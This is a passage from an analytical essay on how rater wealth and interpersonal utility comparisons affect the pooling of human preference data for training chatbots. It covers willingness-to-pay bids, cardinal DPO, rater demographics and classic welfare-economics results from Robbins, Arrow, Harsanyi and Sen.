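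A developer can measure the net change by having members of both groups judge the same pairs in both periods. HUMAINE's data can't be used for this because returning participants received new pairs of chatbots. The kidney study is only a rough guide to how consistent HUMAINE's participants would have been. Its participants made hypothetical life-and-death choices based on eight facts, and people choosing between two similar poems might well change their minds more often.

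## How wealth enters preference data

The experiments in the previous section compared raters by age, gender, politics or ethnicity. Wealth can affect pooled judgements in three ways:

- If raters state their preferences in money, richer people can offer more.
- Wealth affects who takes on paid labelling work and who uses chatbots.
- People who pay for a product or use it heavily may give more feedback on it.

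When every judgement counts once, wealth can only affect who answers or how often. The pooled win rate then has to stay between the win rates of the richer and poorer groups, a limit that doesn't apply when preferences are totalled in money.

### Bids for a better answer

Suppose a company will give all its users either concise or detailed answers, and asks each user how much they would pay per month for the style they prefer. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get one option instead of another. It depends on how strongly they prefer that option and how much they would miss the money.

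Economists often describe the value of money with a logarithm. A 1 per cent change in budget then matters equally to rich and poor, so an extra dollar matters less to the rich. If someone has a budget W and a preference of strength u, the highest price b she would pay satisfies

ln(W − b) + u = ln W

which gives

b = W(1 − exp(−u))

When u is small, b is about W × u, so a person with u = 0.01 would give up about 1 per cent of her budget. Suppose X prefers concise answers, with u = 0.01, and Y prefers detailed ones, with u = 0.02.

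| Monthly budgets | X's bid for concise answers | Y's bid for detailed answers | Higher bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| X has $600, Y has $200 | $5.97 | $3.96 | Concise |
| X has $200, Y has $600 | $1.99 | $11.88 | Detailed |

Swapping the two budgets reverses the result, even though neither person's preference has changed in direction or strength. If the two have $800 between them, concise answers win only if X has at least about two thirds of it. One richer person can also outbid a larger group. A person like X with $4,000 would bid $39.80, slightly more than the combined bids of ten people like Y with $200 each.

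The reversal depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Y bids about twice as much as X when their budgets are equal, so X can win only if her larger budget more than doubles her bid. Under the logarithm, tripling a budget triples the bid. If the value of an extra dollar fell more slowly, with the square root of the budget, tripling the budget would multiply the bid by about 1.7, so detailed answers would win under both distributions. If an extra dollar were worth the same at every level of wealth, budgets wouldn't affect the bids at all.

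*Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto, 2026) discusses the same problem in pricing. It studies a seller with no competitors who charges different prices to different groups of buyers. Placing poorer buyers in a group with richer ones can keep that group's price low, and the buyers willing to pay the most then save the most. Grouping buyers to maximise their total savings can therefore favour the rich.

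Augias and colleagues' alternative gives priority to buyers with low willingness to pay, which they argue makes sense when differences in willingness to pay mostly reflect ability to pay. When Y has $200, for example, her bid is low because she has little money. But if X and Y had equal budgets, X would bid less because she cares less, and giving low bids extra weight would favour her for caring less.

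### When total demand depends on who has the money

The economist W. M. Gorman showed that a population's total demand is unaffected by how income is distributed only if, at given prices, everyone spends an extra dollar in the same way. Moving a dollar from one person to another then reduces the first person's purchases of each good by as much as it increases the second's. X and Y don't meet this condition, because an extra dollar adds about one cent to X's bid for concise answers and two cents to Y's bid for detailed ones.

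Gorman wanted a single set of preferences that would describe the whole population under any distribution of income. In *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024) say that such preferences almost never exist. They use a weaker requirement, which lets the combined preferences change with the income distribution. Their method works for people with homothetic preferences, meaning that at fixed prices they divide their spending in the same proportions at every level of income.

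Let E₁(p) be the lowest cost at which person 1 can reach a fixed level of satisfaction when prices are p, and let β₁ be her share of total income. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that the population buys exactly what one consumer with all the income would buy, if that consumer's cost function E satisfies

ln E(p) = β₁ ln E₁(p) + β₂ ln E₂(p) + …

In one of their examples, each person wants only one good. Suppose X spends her whole budget of $600 on a concise chatbot and Y spends hers of $200 on a detailed one. Together they spend 75 per cent of their money on the concise chatbot. If they swap budgets, that share falls to 25 per cent. Someone looking only at total sales might conclude that tastes had changed, though neither person's had. Shares of income weight the two people's tastes here, just as shares of the judgements weight raters' preferences in a pooled win rate.

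Total demand also reveals little about the people behind it. In another example, a population spends a third of its $3 on good 1 and the rest on good 2. Everyone might divide their spending this way, or one person with $1 might want only good 1 and another with $2 might want only good 2. A tariff then raises the price of good 1 from 1 to 32 and lowers the price of good 2 from 64 to 32. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev measure each person's gain or loss by the change in income that would affect her equally at the old prices. If everyone has the same tastes, the population loses the equivalent of $1.50. If the two people want different goods, it gains about $1.03. (The paper prints a gain of 63/32, or $1.97, but its formula gives 33/32.)

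Prices can also change people's incomes. Someone who sells wheat for a living gets richer when wheat prices rise. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that total demand in such an economy can lack most of the regular patterns found in individual demand, so a group may not behave like one consistent person even if each member chooses consistently.

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu results apply less directly to preference data than Gorman's condition does, because raters don't usually get richer or poorer when one response beats another. Pooled judgements can be inconsistent even without these changes in wealth, as in the earlier cycle where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

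### Whether the winners could compensate the losers

Economists traditionally defend adding up willingness to pay with the Kaldor–Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Under this test, a change is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay the compensation. When X has $600 and Y has $200, X would pay up to $5.97 to switch from detailed to concise answers and Y would need $4.04 to accept the switch, so the switch passes the test. If they exchange budgets, it fails, because X would pay only $1.99 and Y would need $12.12.

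The test therefore gives more influence to people with more money. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make a similar point about AI systems designed to serve society as a whole. If a designer assumes that every extra unit of consumption raises any person's welfare by the same amount, maximising total welfare means maximising total consumption, regardless of who gets it. They contrast this with a rule, associated with John Rawls, that maximises the welfare of the worst-off person.

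Tibor Scitovsky pointed out another problem in 1941. The test can approve a change and then approve going back. This can happen when the change also moves money between people:

| | Answers | X's budget | Y's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | Detailed | $600 | $200 |
| Situation 2 | Concise | $200 | $600 |

After a move from situation 1 to situation 2, Y could give X $395, leaving X with $595 and Y with $205. Both would then be better off than in situation 1, so the move passes the test. X would have paid a net $5 for concise answers worth $5.97 to her, and Y would have received a net $5 for a loss that $4.04 would cover.

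If they are already in situation 2, moving back also passes. X could give Y $395, leaving X with $205 and Y with $595. Y has then paid $5 for detailed answers worth $11.88 to her, and X has received $5 for a loss that $2.01 would cover.

The reversal happens only if the decision makes people much richer or poorer. If budgets stay at $600 and $200, the switch to concise answers passes the test but the switch back does not, because Y would pay only $3.96 for it and X would need $6.03 to accept it. Choosing a chatbot's style is unlikely to move hundreds of dollars between its users. For preference data, the more serious problem is that the result depends on how much money people had at the start.

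### Collecting willingness to pay from raters

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) asked raters to value responses in money because choosing between two responses doesn't show how much better one is. In the paper's example, model A fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B gives slightly better answers on two others. The medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons even though A is far better overall.

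They prove that no training method using only ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model:

1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model is better on one prompt and the second is better on the other.
2. Imagine two people who agree about the better response to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They prefer different models.
3. Their ordinal answers are identical, so any training method has to choose the same model for both.
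4. That model is wrong for one of them.

The theorem applies even with only one rater, so it isn't about how to combine different people's preferences. It shows that some failures are unavoidable, but not how common they are.

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements from five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced workers from Upwork. The prompts and responses came from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Raters chose the better response, then stated the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. Whitfill and Slocum estimated that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone. The payments were hypothetical. Raters earned about $15 an hour on average, with bonuses for accuracy, which Whitfill and Slocum judged by agreement between raters. In some of the data, raters valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth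 1, rather than in money.

The paper is unclear about whether raters had a fixed budget. According to a figure caption, they valued all the prompts out of a fixed total, but the description of the instructions doesn't mention one, and the conclusion lists fixed budgets as future work. Giving every rater the same number of points to divide would stop richer people from bidding more, but it would also hide whether one rater cared more about the whole set of prompts than another.

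### Training on the money values

Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared-error loss, which fits the score gap between two responses to the stated amounts. If several people value the same pair, the best-fitting gap is their average bid, counting a bid for the other response as negative. If the reward model were trained on raw dollar bids from X and Y, wealth would affect it directly. A concise answer would score $1.00 higher than a detailed one in the original distribution and $4.95 lower after the exchange.

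They compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses these amounts, called cardinal DPO.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the rater prefers overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favours the response the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with each pair weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
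| Beats GPT-4's answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

In the first test, the two models differed on only three prompts, so a rater could judge each model as a whole. The two methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases, and cardinal DPO was right in 92 per cent of those. This supports the claim that data on strength of preference helps when a model has to do worse on one prompt to do better on another. But Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the test and expanded one that looked promising, so a fresh trial might find a smaller advantage.

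The other results suggest that cardinal DPO mainly shifts training towards pairs with large stated differences and away from style. The size of the benefit depends on the training settings. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, cardinal DPO favoured the rater's preferred response 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for ordinary DPO. With a coefficient of 0.25, both did so only 34 per cent of the time. In a separate simulation, where an existing reward model supplied the judgements, the cardinal method's average score was 50 per cent higher.

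None of these tests compared richer and poorer raters. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that an extra dollar has the same value at every level of wealth, which would mean that budgets don't affect bids.

### What dividing by the standard deviation removes

Whitfill and Slocum propose putting raters on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of all the amounts she gave. This removes the effect of wealth in the example. Each of a person's bids is W times a number that depends only on u, so their standard deviation is also proportional to W, and the division cancels W. For small bids this works even without the logarithm, because a person's wealth raises or lowers all her bids in roughly the same proportion.

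But the division also removes real differences in how much people care. Suppose X and Y each value two more improvements, so that X's three preference strengths are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and Y's are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06.

| | X's bid for concise answers | Y's bid for detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| In dollars, when X has $600 | 5.97 | 3.96 |
| In dollars, when Y has $600 | 1.99 | 11.88 |
| After division, with either distribution | 1.24 | 1.26 |

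After the division, exchanging the budgets has no effect. But Y would give up twice as large a share of her budget as X for every improvement, and that difference has almost disappeared too. The standard deviation can't distinguish a person who bids more because she is rich from one who bids more because she cares more. (Whether we can compare how much two people care is a separate dispute.)

Whitfill and Slocum justify the division by proving that multiplying all the values by the same positive number doesn't change which model is preferred. This is true for one person's values, but when a developer adds up several people's values, dividing only Y's by two halves her influence on the total.

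Their choice makes more sense because they are trying to measure the developer's preference, and they say explicitly that they aren't combining the preferences of different people. This is the extension role Coyne describes, in which raters apply the developer's standards. If Y's amounts are larger than X's, the developer can treat that as a difference in how the two raters use the scale, as when two teachers mark the same essays with different generosity. But the instructions asked raters what they themselves would pay, which may differ from what the developer would pay.

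The developer's target is what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals. Social alignment takes account of everyone the system affects. A developer who wants social alignment can't treat differences between raters as only differences in scale, because some raters may really have more at stake.

### Paid work and the raters' incomes

Most preference data contain no money values. In such data, wealth changes the result only if it affects who gives the judgements and richer people tend to prefer different responses from poorer people.

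There is a little evidence that rich and poor raters judge differently. For *Born With a Silver Spoon?* (2024), four people judged 1,000 ethical disputes between an underprivileged person and someone else. Two had grown up in wealthy families and earned more than $200,000 a year. The other two had grown up in poor families and earned less than $40,000. Agreement within each pair was high, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Between the pairs, kappa was only 0.14.

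The wealthier pair blamed the other party in 47 per cent of cases and the poorer pair in 36 per cent. These percentages and the kappa imply that the two pairs gave the same verdict in about 58 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent by chance. But two people in each group aren't enough to separate the effect of income from individual opinion. The study also compared different people, so it doesn't show that anyone's judgement would change if they became richer.

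Developers don't always record their raters' incomes. *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual system, reports that raters were chosen for their language skills, paid 30 Canadian dollars an hour, and not formally asked about their social or economic background. The researchers believed that the raters' backgrounds had not affected the judgements, but couldn't test this without the information.

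*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, includes a breakdown of its raters' household income. No income band contained more than 15 per cent of the raters. All of them lived in the United Kingdom and had at least an undergraduate degree, so even with a good mix of incomes, the group would leave out poorer people without degrees.

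The same hourly wage also attracts different people in different places. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) found that online workers in the United States, Spain and Germany had higher household incomes than those in India, Indonesia and the Philippines. Venezuelan workers reported by far the lowest incomes. The figures are old, but paying the same rate everywhere still makes the work more attractive where other jobs pay less.

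Research platforms may also have few people at either end of the scale. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific. Participants placed themselves on a social ladder from 1 to 10, which the researchers divided into lower (1–3), middle (4–7) and upper (8–10) groups. So many of the first 501 people in the main study were in the middle group that the researchers had to seek out another 380 from the lower and upper groups.

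### Feedback from frequent and paying users

Product feedback comes from people who use a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily. If daily users gave feedback 30 times a month and other users gave it four times, daily users would supply 88 per cent of the feedback, although they make up about half of all users and a quarter of adults.

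Daily users may also be better off than average. Bassignana and colleagues found that people who placed themselves higher on the ladder used chatbots more often. The association is fairly modest, though they call it strong. Their test statistic corresponds to a Cramér's V of about 0.18, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The ladder measures how people see their social position, which isn't the same as wealth.

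The upper group on the ladder also used chatbots more for technical questions, while the lower group used them more for entertainment. Prompts from the lower group averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for the upper group. If wealthier users ask more questions about code, they will have more influence over what counts as a good answer about code and less over responses to requests they rarely make.

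Paying users could have even more influence, since subscriptions often allow more use and so more chances to give feedback. This is plausible but not established, because it is often unclear whether companies train on this feedback. Companies that do could reduce paying users' influence by asking free users for feedback more often or by leaving business customers' conversations out of the training data.

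Paid labelling and product feedback can shift the result in opposite directions. Suppose there are equal numbers of richer and poorer people, and response A wins 45 per cent of judgements from the richer group and 60 per cent from the poorer group.

| Source of the judgements | Poorer group's share | A's pooled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid labelling, with poorer people supplying twice as much | 67% | 55% |
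| Equal participation | 50% | 52.5% |
| Product feedback, with richer people supplying twice as much | 33% | 50% |

If the two groups became equally wealthy and participated equally as a result, A's win rate would fall in the paid data and rise in the product data. A company that combined both sources might see little overall change, because the effects would partly cancel.

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that changes raters' wealth while holding their preferences fixed. To test how wealth affects money bids, a researcher could randomly give participants large or small sums and let them really spend the money on better answers. Random assignment would make the two groups' tastes similar on average. The effect might be smaller than in everyday life, because participants would also have their own money and an extra $50 might barely change how rich they felt. Measuring the effect on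 participation would require following the same people after their incomes changed, to see whether they stopped doing paid labelling or began using chatbots more.

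## The debate over comparing preferences between people

Economists and philosophers have argued for well over a century about whether anything can show that one person cares more than another. Suppose one person gains 1 from option A, while two people gain 0.4 each from option B. A has the larger total gain, 1 to 0.8. If we double the numbers we use for the two people's gains, B has the larger total, 1.6 to 1, although nobody's preferences have changed.

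Doubling the units has the same effect as counting each of the two people twice, since four gains of 0.4 also add up to 1.6. In general, if n people each gain u and we multiply their units by a, they add n × a × u to the total. Counting each of them a times would add the same amount, so choosing a person's units amounts to choosing how many times to count that person.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) gives an example with two populations of equal size. In population 1, 90 per cent of people gain 1 from option A and the rest lose 1. In population 2, 30 per cent gain 1 and the rest lose 1. The average gain is 0.8 in population 1 and −0.4 in population 2, so the total is 0.4 and A wins. If everyone in population 2 feels three times as strongly, the total is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and A loses. The options tie when population 2's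 units are exactly twice as large. This matches the earlier example, where the two groups of raters preferred A at the same rates and the options tied when group 2 supplied twice as many judgements as group 1.

The economist William Stanley Jevons saw in the nineteenth century that such differences in units might be undetectable. In a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) quote at the start of *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, he supposed that one person's mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another's. If she were more sensitive to everything in the same ratio, nobody could discover the difference, because she would make the same choices as anyone else who ranked the options as she did.

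An interpersonal comparison can concern levels (which of two people is better off) or differences (which of them gains more from a change), as *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* explains. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give an example of each that they think nobody could sensibly deny: they themselves are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome, and a donor who gives $5 for mosquito nets loses less than a child can expect to gain from protection against malaria.

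### Robbins and the missing test

Lionel Robbins (1932), in *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, attacked an argument for redistribution that, by his account, most English economists accepted:

1. The more a person has of anything, the less she values one more unit of it.
2. So the more income a person has, the less she values extra income.
3. So a rich person values an extra pound less than a poor person does.
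4. So moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, provided that production doesn't suffer.

Robbins objected to step 3, which moves from one person's scale of values to a comparison between two people's scales. If we disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, we can ask him or watch what he buys. But if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, we can't settle it by asking them, because each may claim to get more. A blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction, and neither man can observe the other's mind.

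People make such comparisons every day, but their assumptions vary, and Robbins thought this showed that the assumptions are conventions. He imagined a man who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste. We might find this hateful, Robbins wrote, but we could not prove it wrong. He was willing to let governments assume that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction, as long as they defended the assumption as convenient or moral, not as scientific. In his view, even proof that a policy would increase total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to adopt it.

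One weak point in Robbins's argument is the step from "we cannot test this" to "this is a value judgement". We can't test whether Julius Caesar had a headache on the morning he crossed the Rubicon, but that doesn't make it a question of values. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, makes a related criticism of Robbins's book as a whole, where he finds two arguments for keeping ethics out of economics: that science can judge means but not ends, and that no "ought" follows from an "is". He thinks neither supports so strong a separation.

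Doubts about other minds may also undermine claims about what a single person prefers. Robbins accepted that we can learn what A prefers by asking him, although we can't look into A's mind to check the answer. If words and behaviour are evidence that someone is in pain, they seem to be some evidence of how bad the pain is. Ng (1997) argues along these lines that economists should return to happiness, cardinal utility and interpersonal comparison, whereas most modern economists prefer to rely on observable choices.

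But agreement about such evidence may not show that preferences can be compared between people. As two people get to know each other, they increasingly agree about whose preference is stronger, and Narens and Luce (1983) suspect that this is the main reason people believe utilities can be compared. They argue that the inference is probably faulty. Two friends could agree on an exchange rate between their preferences even if no such rate existed beforehand.

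Robbins's position was less extreme than his reputation. According to an article in Mises Wire, he did not dismiss interpersonal comparisons as meaningless when he returned to the subject in 1938. Murray Rothbard, who rejected all such comparisons, complained in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that Robbins's fallback assumption of equal capacity let economists carry on as if they could make them. Even Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had doubts. In a passage that Binmore (2009) quotes at the start of *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Bentham likened adding up different people's happiness to adding 20 apples to 20 pears, but said that political reasoning could not do without it.

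### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Kenneth Arrow, who shared Robbins's doubts, asked in 1951 how far a group can get with rankings alone. He set four conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
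- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options. A group of two shows why. Suppose Ann prefers x to y, Bob prefers y to x, and the rule sides with Ann. By independence, it must side with her whenever she prefers x to y and Bob prefers y to x. Now let Ann rank x over y over z, while Bob ranks y over z over x. The group puts x above y because Ann does, and y above z because both do. To be consistent, it must also put x above z, even though only Ann prefers x to z. By independence, Ann therefore also wins whenever she prefers x to z and Bob disagrees. Repeating the argument with other rankings shows that the group must follow Ann on every pair, so she is a dictator. Declaring a tie between x and y would not avoid this, because the group would still have to put x above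 z.

The Borda count meets the other conditions by giving up independence. Stanford's textbook chapter shows that it satisfies a weaker version, in which the group's ranking of x and y may also depend on how many options each person places between them. The Borda count in effect treats that number as a measure of how strongly the person prefers one to the other, and assumes that one place in the ranking is worth the same to everybody. It therefore compares the strength of different people's preferences, even though voters submit only rankings.

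Letting people report how strongly they prefer each option does not remove Arrow's problem unless we can also compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. Amartya Sen showed this in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He let each person submit cardinal utilities with their own units and zero point. Replacing one person's utilities u with a × u + b, for any positive a and any b, then does not change what that person has reported, so the group ranking must stay the same.

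Using utilities instead of rankings doesn't help if utilities can't be compared between people, because each person supplies only two numbers about any two options. Suppose Ann gives x a utility of 10 and y a utility of 0, while Bob gives x 0 and y 1. Dividing Ann's numbers by ten and multiplying Bob's by ten gives her 1 and 0, and him 0 and 10. Ann seems to care more before the change, and Bob seems to care more after it. A rule that must treat both cases alike can use only the direction of each preference. Since independence requires the rule to rank two options using only the utilities of those two, it has no more information than the rankings Arrow allowed.

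### Which comparisons each rule needs

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) worked out which rules for combining preferences become possible when we can compare people in some respects but not others. Each kind of comparison corresponds to a set of changes in people's utility numbers that should not affect the group ranking.

| What we can compare between people | Changes that must not affect the result | Rule this permits |
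|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a × u + b, with a separate a and b for each person | Only a dictatorship, given Arrow's other conditions |
| Differences | a × u + b, with the same a for everyone and a separate b for each person | The sum of utilities |
| Levels | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | Maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person is best off |

Suppose option A gives Ann 9 and Bob 2, while option B gives Ann 5 and Bob 4. A has the higher sum, 11 to 9, but B ranks higher under maximin because its worst-off person has 4 instead of 2.

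If we add 10 to both of Bob's numbers, the sum still favours A, by 21 to 19. Maximin switches to A, because Ann is now the worst-off person under both options and does better under A, where she has 9. Maximin therefore requires us to know who is better off, which a sum doesn't. If we instead replace every number with its logarithm, the sum switches to B, by about 3.00 to 2.89. Maximin still favours B, because the order of the four numbers is unchanged, so only the sum requires us to know how much people gain.

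D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that when only differences in utility can be compared between people, adding up utilities is the only rule that respects unanimous preferences, satisfies independence and treats people alike. When levels can be compared instead, the result is leximin if people unaffected by a choice must also have no influence on it and the rule must show at least a slight concern for the worse off. Leximin is a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person.

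These comparisons need not be exact. Sen's example was the emperor Nero, who supposedly enjoyed watching Rome burn. We can deny that the fire raised total welfare without knowing the exact exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and other Romans' suffering, because the total falls at every plausible rate. In the example with gains of 1 and 0.4, B has the larger total only if the two people's units should be more than 1.25 times as large as we first assumed. Someone who is confident that the correct multiplier is between 0.8 and 1.2 can choose A. If it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, we can't tell which option has the larger total.

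### Harsanyi's theorem and the impartial observer

D'Aspremont and Gevers assumed that we can compare differences in utility across people. John Harsanyi tried to derive a utilitarian sum from people's choices between gambles. He used von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which gives a person's best outcome a value of 1 and her worst a value of 0. If she is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 0.7. When her choices are consistent enough, she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

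Harsanyi's aggregation theorem (1955) makes three assumptions. Every individual maximises expected utility, the group's ranking of gambles also follows expected utility, and the group agrees with any preference that everyone shares. The group must then be maximising

W = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + …

where u₁ is person 1's utility and λ₁ is a weight that isn't negative. The main idea is that two gambles with the same expected utility for everyone must be equally good for the group, so W can depend only on the individual utilities. Tossing a coin between two gambles gives each person the average of her two expected utilities, and must also give the group the average of its two values. Apart from an added constant, only a weighted sum always behaves in this way.

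The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we double a person's units and halve her weight λ, the group's ranking stays the same. As Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey point out, the theorem can't justify counting everyone equally unless the units already have some meaning across people. In the opening example, weights of 1, 1 and 1 put A ahead, while weights of 1, 2 and 2 put B ahead, and both sets of weights satisfy all three assumptions.

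Harsanyi's other argument, from 1953, supplies equal weights. An impartial observer chooses between options as if she had the same chance of turning out to be each person affected, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. With three people, an option's expected utility is therefore the average of their three utilities. If she accepts the original units, that average is 0.33 for A and 0.27 for B. But she first has to decide whether the first person's gain of 1 from A is two and a half times the gain of 0.4 that each of the others gets from B, which is the comparison the argument was meant to provide.

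Harsanyi's impartial observer also treats inequality between people as a risk to herself. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 people in the United Kingdom to choose between gambles about their own lives, set in a medical context. Participants also chose between societies with more or less equal life satisfaction, without knowing which place would be theirs. Most disliked risk, but they disliked inequality more, whatever their politics. This suggests that we can't learn how much inequality people would accept just by measuring how they feel about personal risk. It doesn't refute Harsanyi, who was describing how an impartial person ought to reason.

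Sen and the economist John Weymark made the deeper objection that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not measure well-being. Suppose a person is indifferent between a middling outcome and a 70 per cent chance of the best one. The middling outcome may be 70 per cent as good for her as the best one, or it may be only half as good and she dislikes risk. Her choices between gambles are the same in both cases. Harsanyi's theorem then shows only that the group maximises a sum of numbers that represent preferences, which may not be the sum of well-being that utilitarians care about.

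Adding up well-being and adding up utilities can rank options differently. Suppose everyone dislikes risk, so that a person with well-being w has a utility of √w. Option A gives two people well-being of 100 and 0, and option B gives them 36 each. Total well-being is higher under A, by 100 to 72, but total utility is higher under B, by 12 to 10. With equal weights, B ranks higher under Harsanyi's formula, while a utilitarian who adds up well-being would choose A.

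The objection assumes that we can measure well-being without using choices between gambles. Some philosophers, including John Broome and Hilary Greaves, defend treating utility differences as differences in well-being. One argument for this is that "twice as good for her" has no clear meaning until we say how she should weigh one benefit against another, and gambles give us a way to do that. Even if this is right, it only lets us compare the sizes of one person's own gains, and we still need a way to compare them with another person's.

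### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi hoped to find that exchange rate in extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. If she ranks all such positions, her ranking compares levels of well-being. If she also ranks gambles between them, her ranking may compare differences in well-being too.

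Makena could never be Laurence, so some philosophers doubt that such preferences make sense. Greaves and Lederman think they do, because Makena only has to rank pairs, each made up of a possible world and a person in it. She can do this without imagining that she is Laurence. Her ordinary preferences rank pairs in which the person is always Makena.

The harder problem is whose extended preferences should count. Harsanyi claimed that everyone fundamentally has the same ones. He argued that people's tastes differ because their genes and histories differ, so if we include those causes in the description of each life, everyone should rank the lives in the same order. *Extended preferences* (Broome, 1998) rejects this argument on the grounds that it confuses the causes of preferences with their objects.

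In an example that Greaves and Lederman borrow from him, Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil values money more. Even if both consider the whole lives of a banker and an academic, including the banker's love of money and the upbringing that produced it, Olga can still prefer the academic's life and Neil the banker's. Their different histories have given them different views about complete lives, and describing those histories doesn't remove the disagreement.

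If people's extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them, so the problem of aggregation returns. The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends the extended preferences approach in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*. He has proposed elsewhere that one life counts as at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences rank it that way. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) object that rational people disagree so widely that this rule would make many lives incomparable. They show that a version of Arrow's theorem also applies to extended preferences, and recommend giving up the theorem's independence condition.

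They also found a conflict between extended preferences and the idea that people are better off when they get what they prefer for themselves. We can see it by giving Olga and Neil particular job offers. Suppose Neil's university post would be better than Olga's, while Olga's job at a bank would be better than Neil's. Both of them agree about these two facts. Four comparisons follow:

1. Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers that for herself.
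2. Being Olga the banker is better than being Neil the banker, because both of them prefer her bank job.
3. Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers that for himself.
4. Being Neil the academic is better than being Olga the academic, because both of them prefer his university post.

Together, these four comparisons imply that Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic. Nobody can be better off than herself, so we must reject at least one of the principles behind the comparisons.

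A defender of extended preferences could require everyone to accept each person's preferences about their own life. Olga would then have to agree that being Neil is better when he is a banker, and the cycle would disappear. But Olga may think so little of a banker's values that she would rather they were frustrated if she had them. This seems compatible with her being rational and well informed.

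Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences must either contradict people's preferences about their own lives, leave most lives incomparable, or be tied so closely to beliefs about which lives are better that those beliefs no longer have any independent basis.

Comparing well-being between people is a problem for theories that derive well-being entirely from preferences. Someone who thinks well-being consists of pleasure can compare people by the similarity of their brain states, and someone who thinks it consists of things like knowledge and friendship can compare their circumstances. Broome argues that information about preferences alone can never support comparisons between people. Since he thinks such comparisons are possible, he concludes that well-being must depend on something besides preferences.

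### Normalising by range

Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. He argued that a preference theory does allow one way of comparing people, but that the results are unacceptable. His argument has three premises:

1. If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, the only way to compare two people is the zero–one rule, which gives each person's best outcome a value of 1 and her worst a value of 0.
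2. The zero–one rule is morally unacceptable.
3. A theory of well-being must allow morally acceptable comparisons between people.

It follows that well-being isn't the satisfaction of preferences. Hausman spent most of the article on premise 1. He argued that, on a preference theory, utility is only a position in someone's ranking. With ordinal preferences, we can recognise the top and bottom of each ranking, but can't say whether one person's position between them is higher than another's. Counting the options below each person's position doesn't work, because we can always divide one option into two, and there are infinitely many gambles between any best and worst outcome.

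Cardinal utilities help only if they have an upper and a lower limit. Each person's position is then

(u − worst) / (best − worst)

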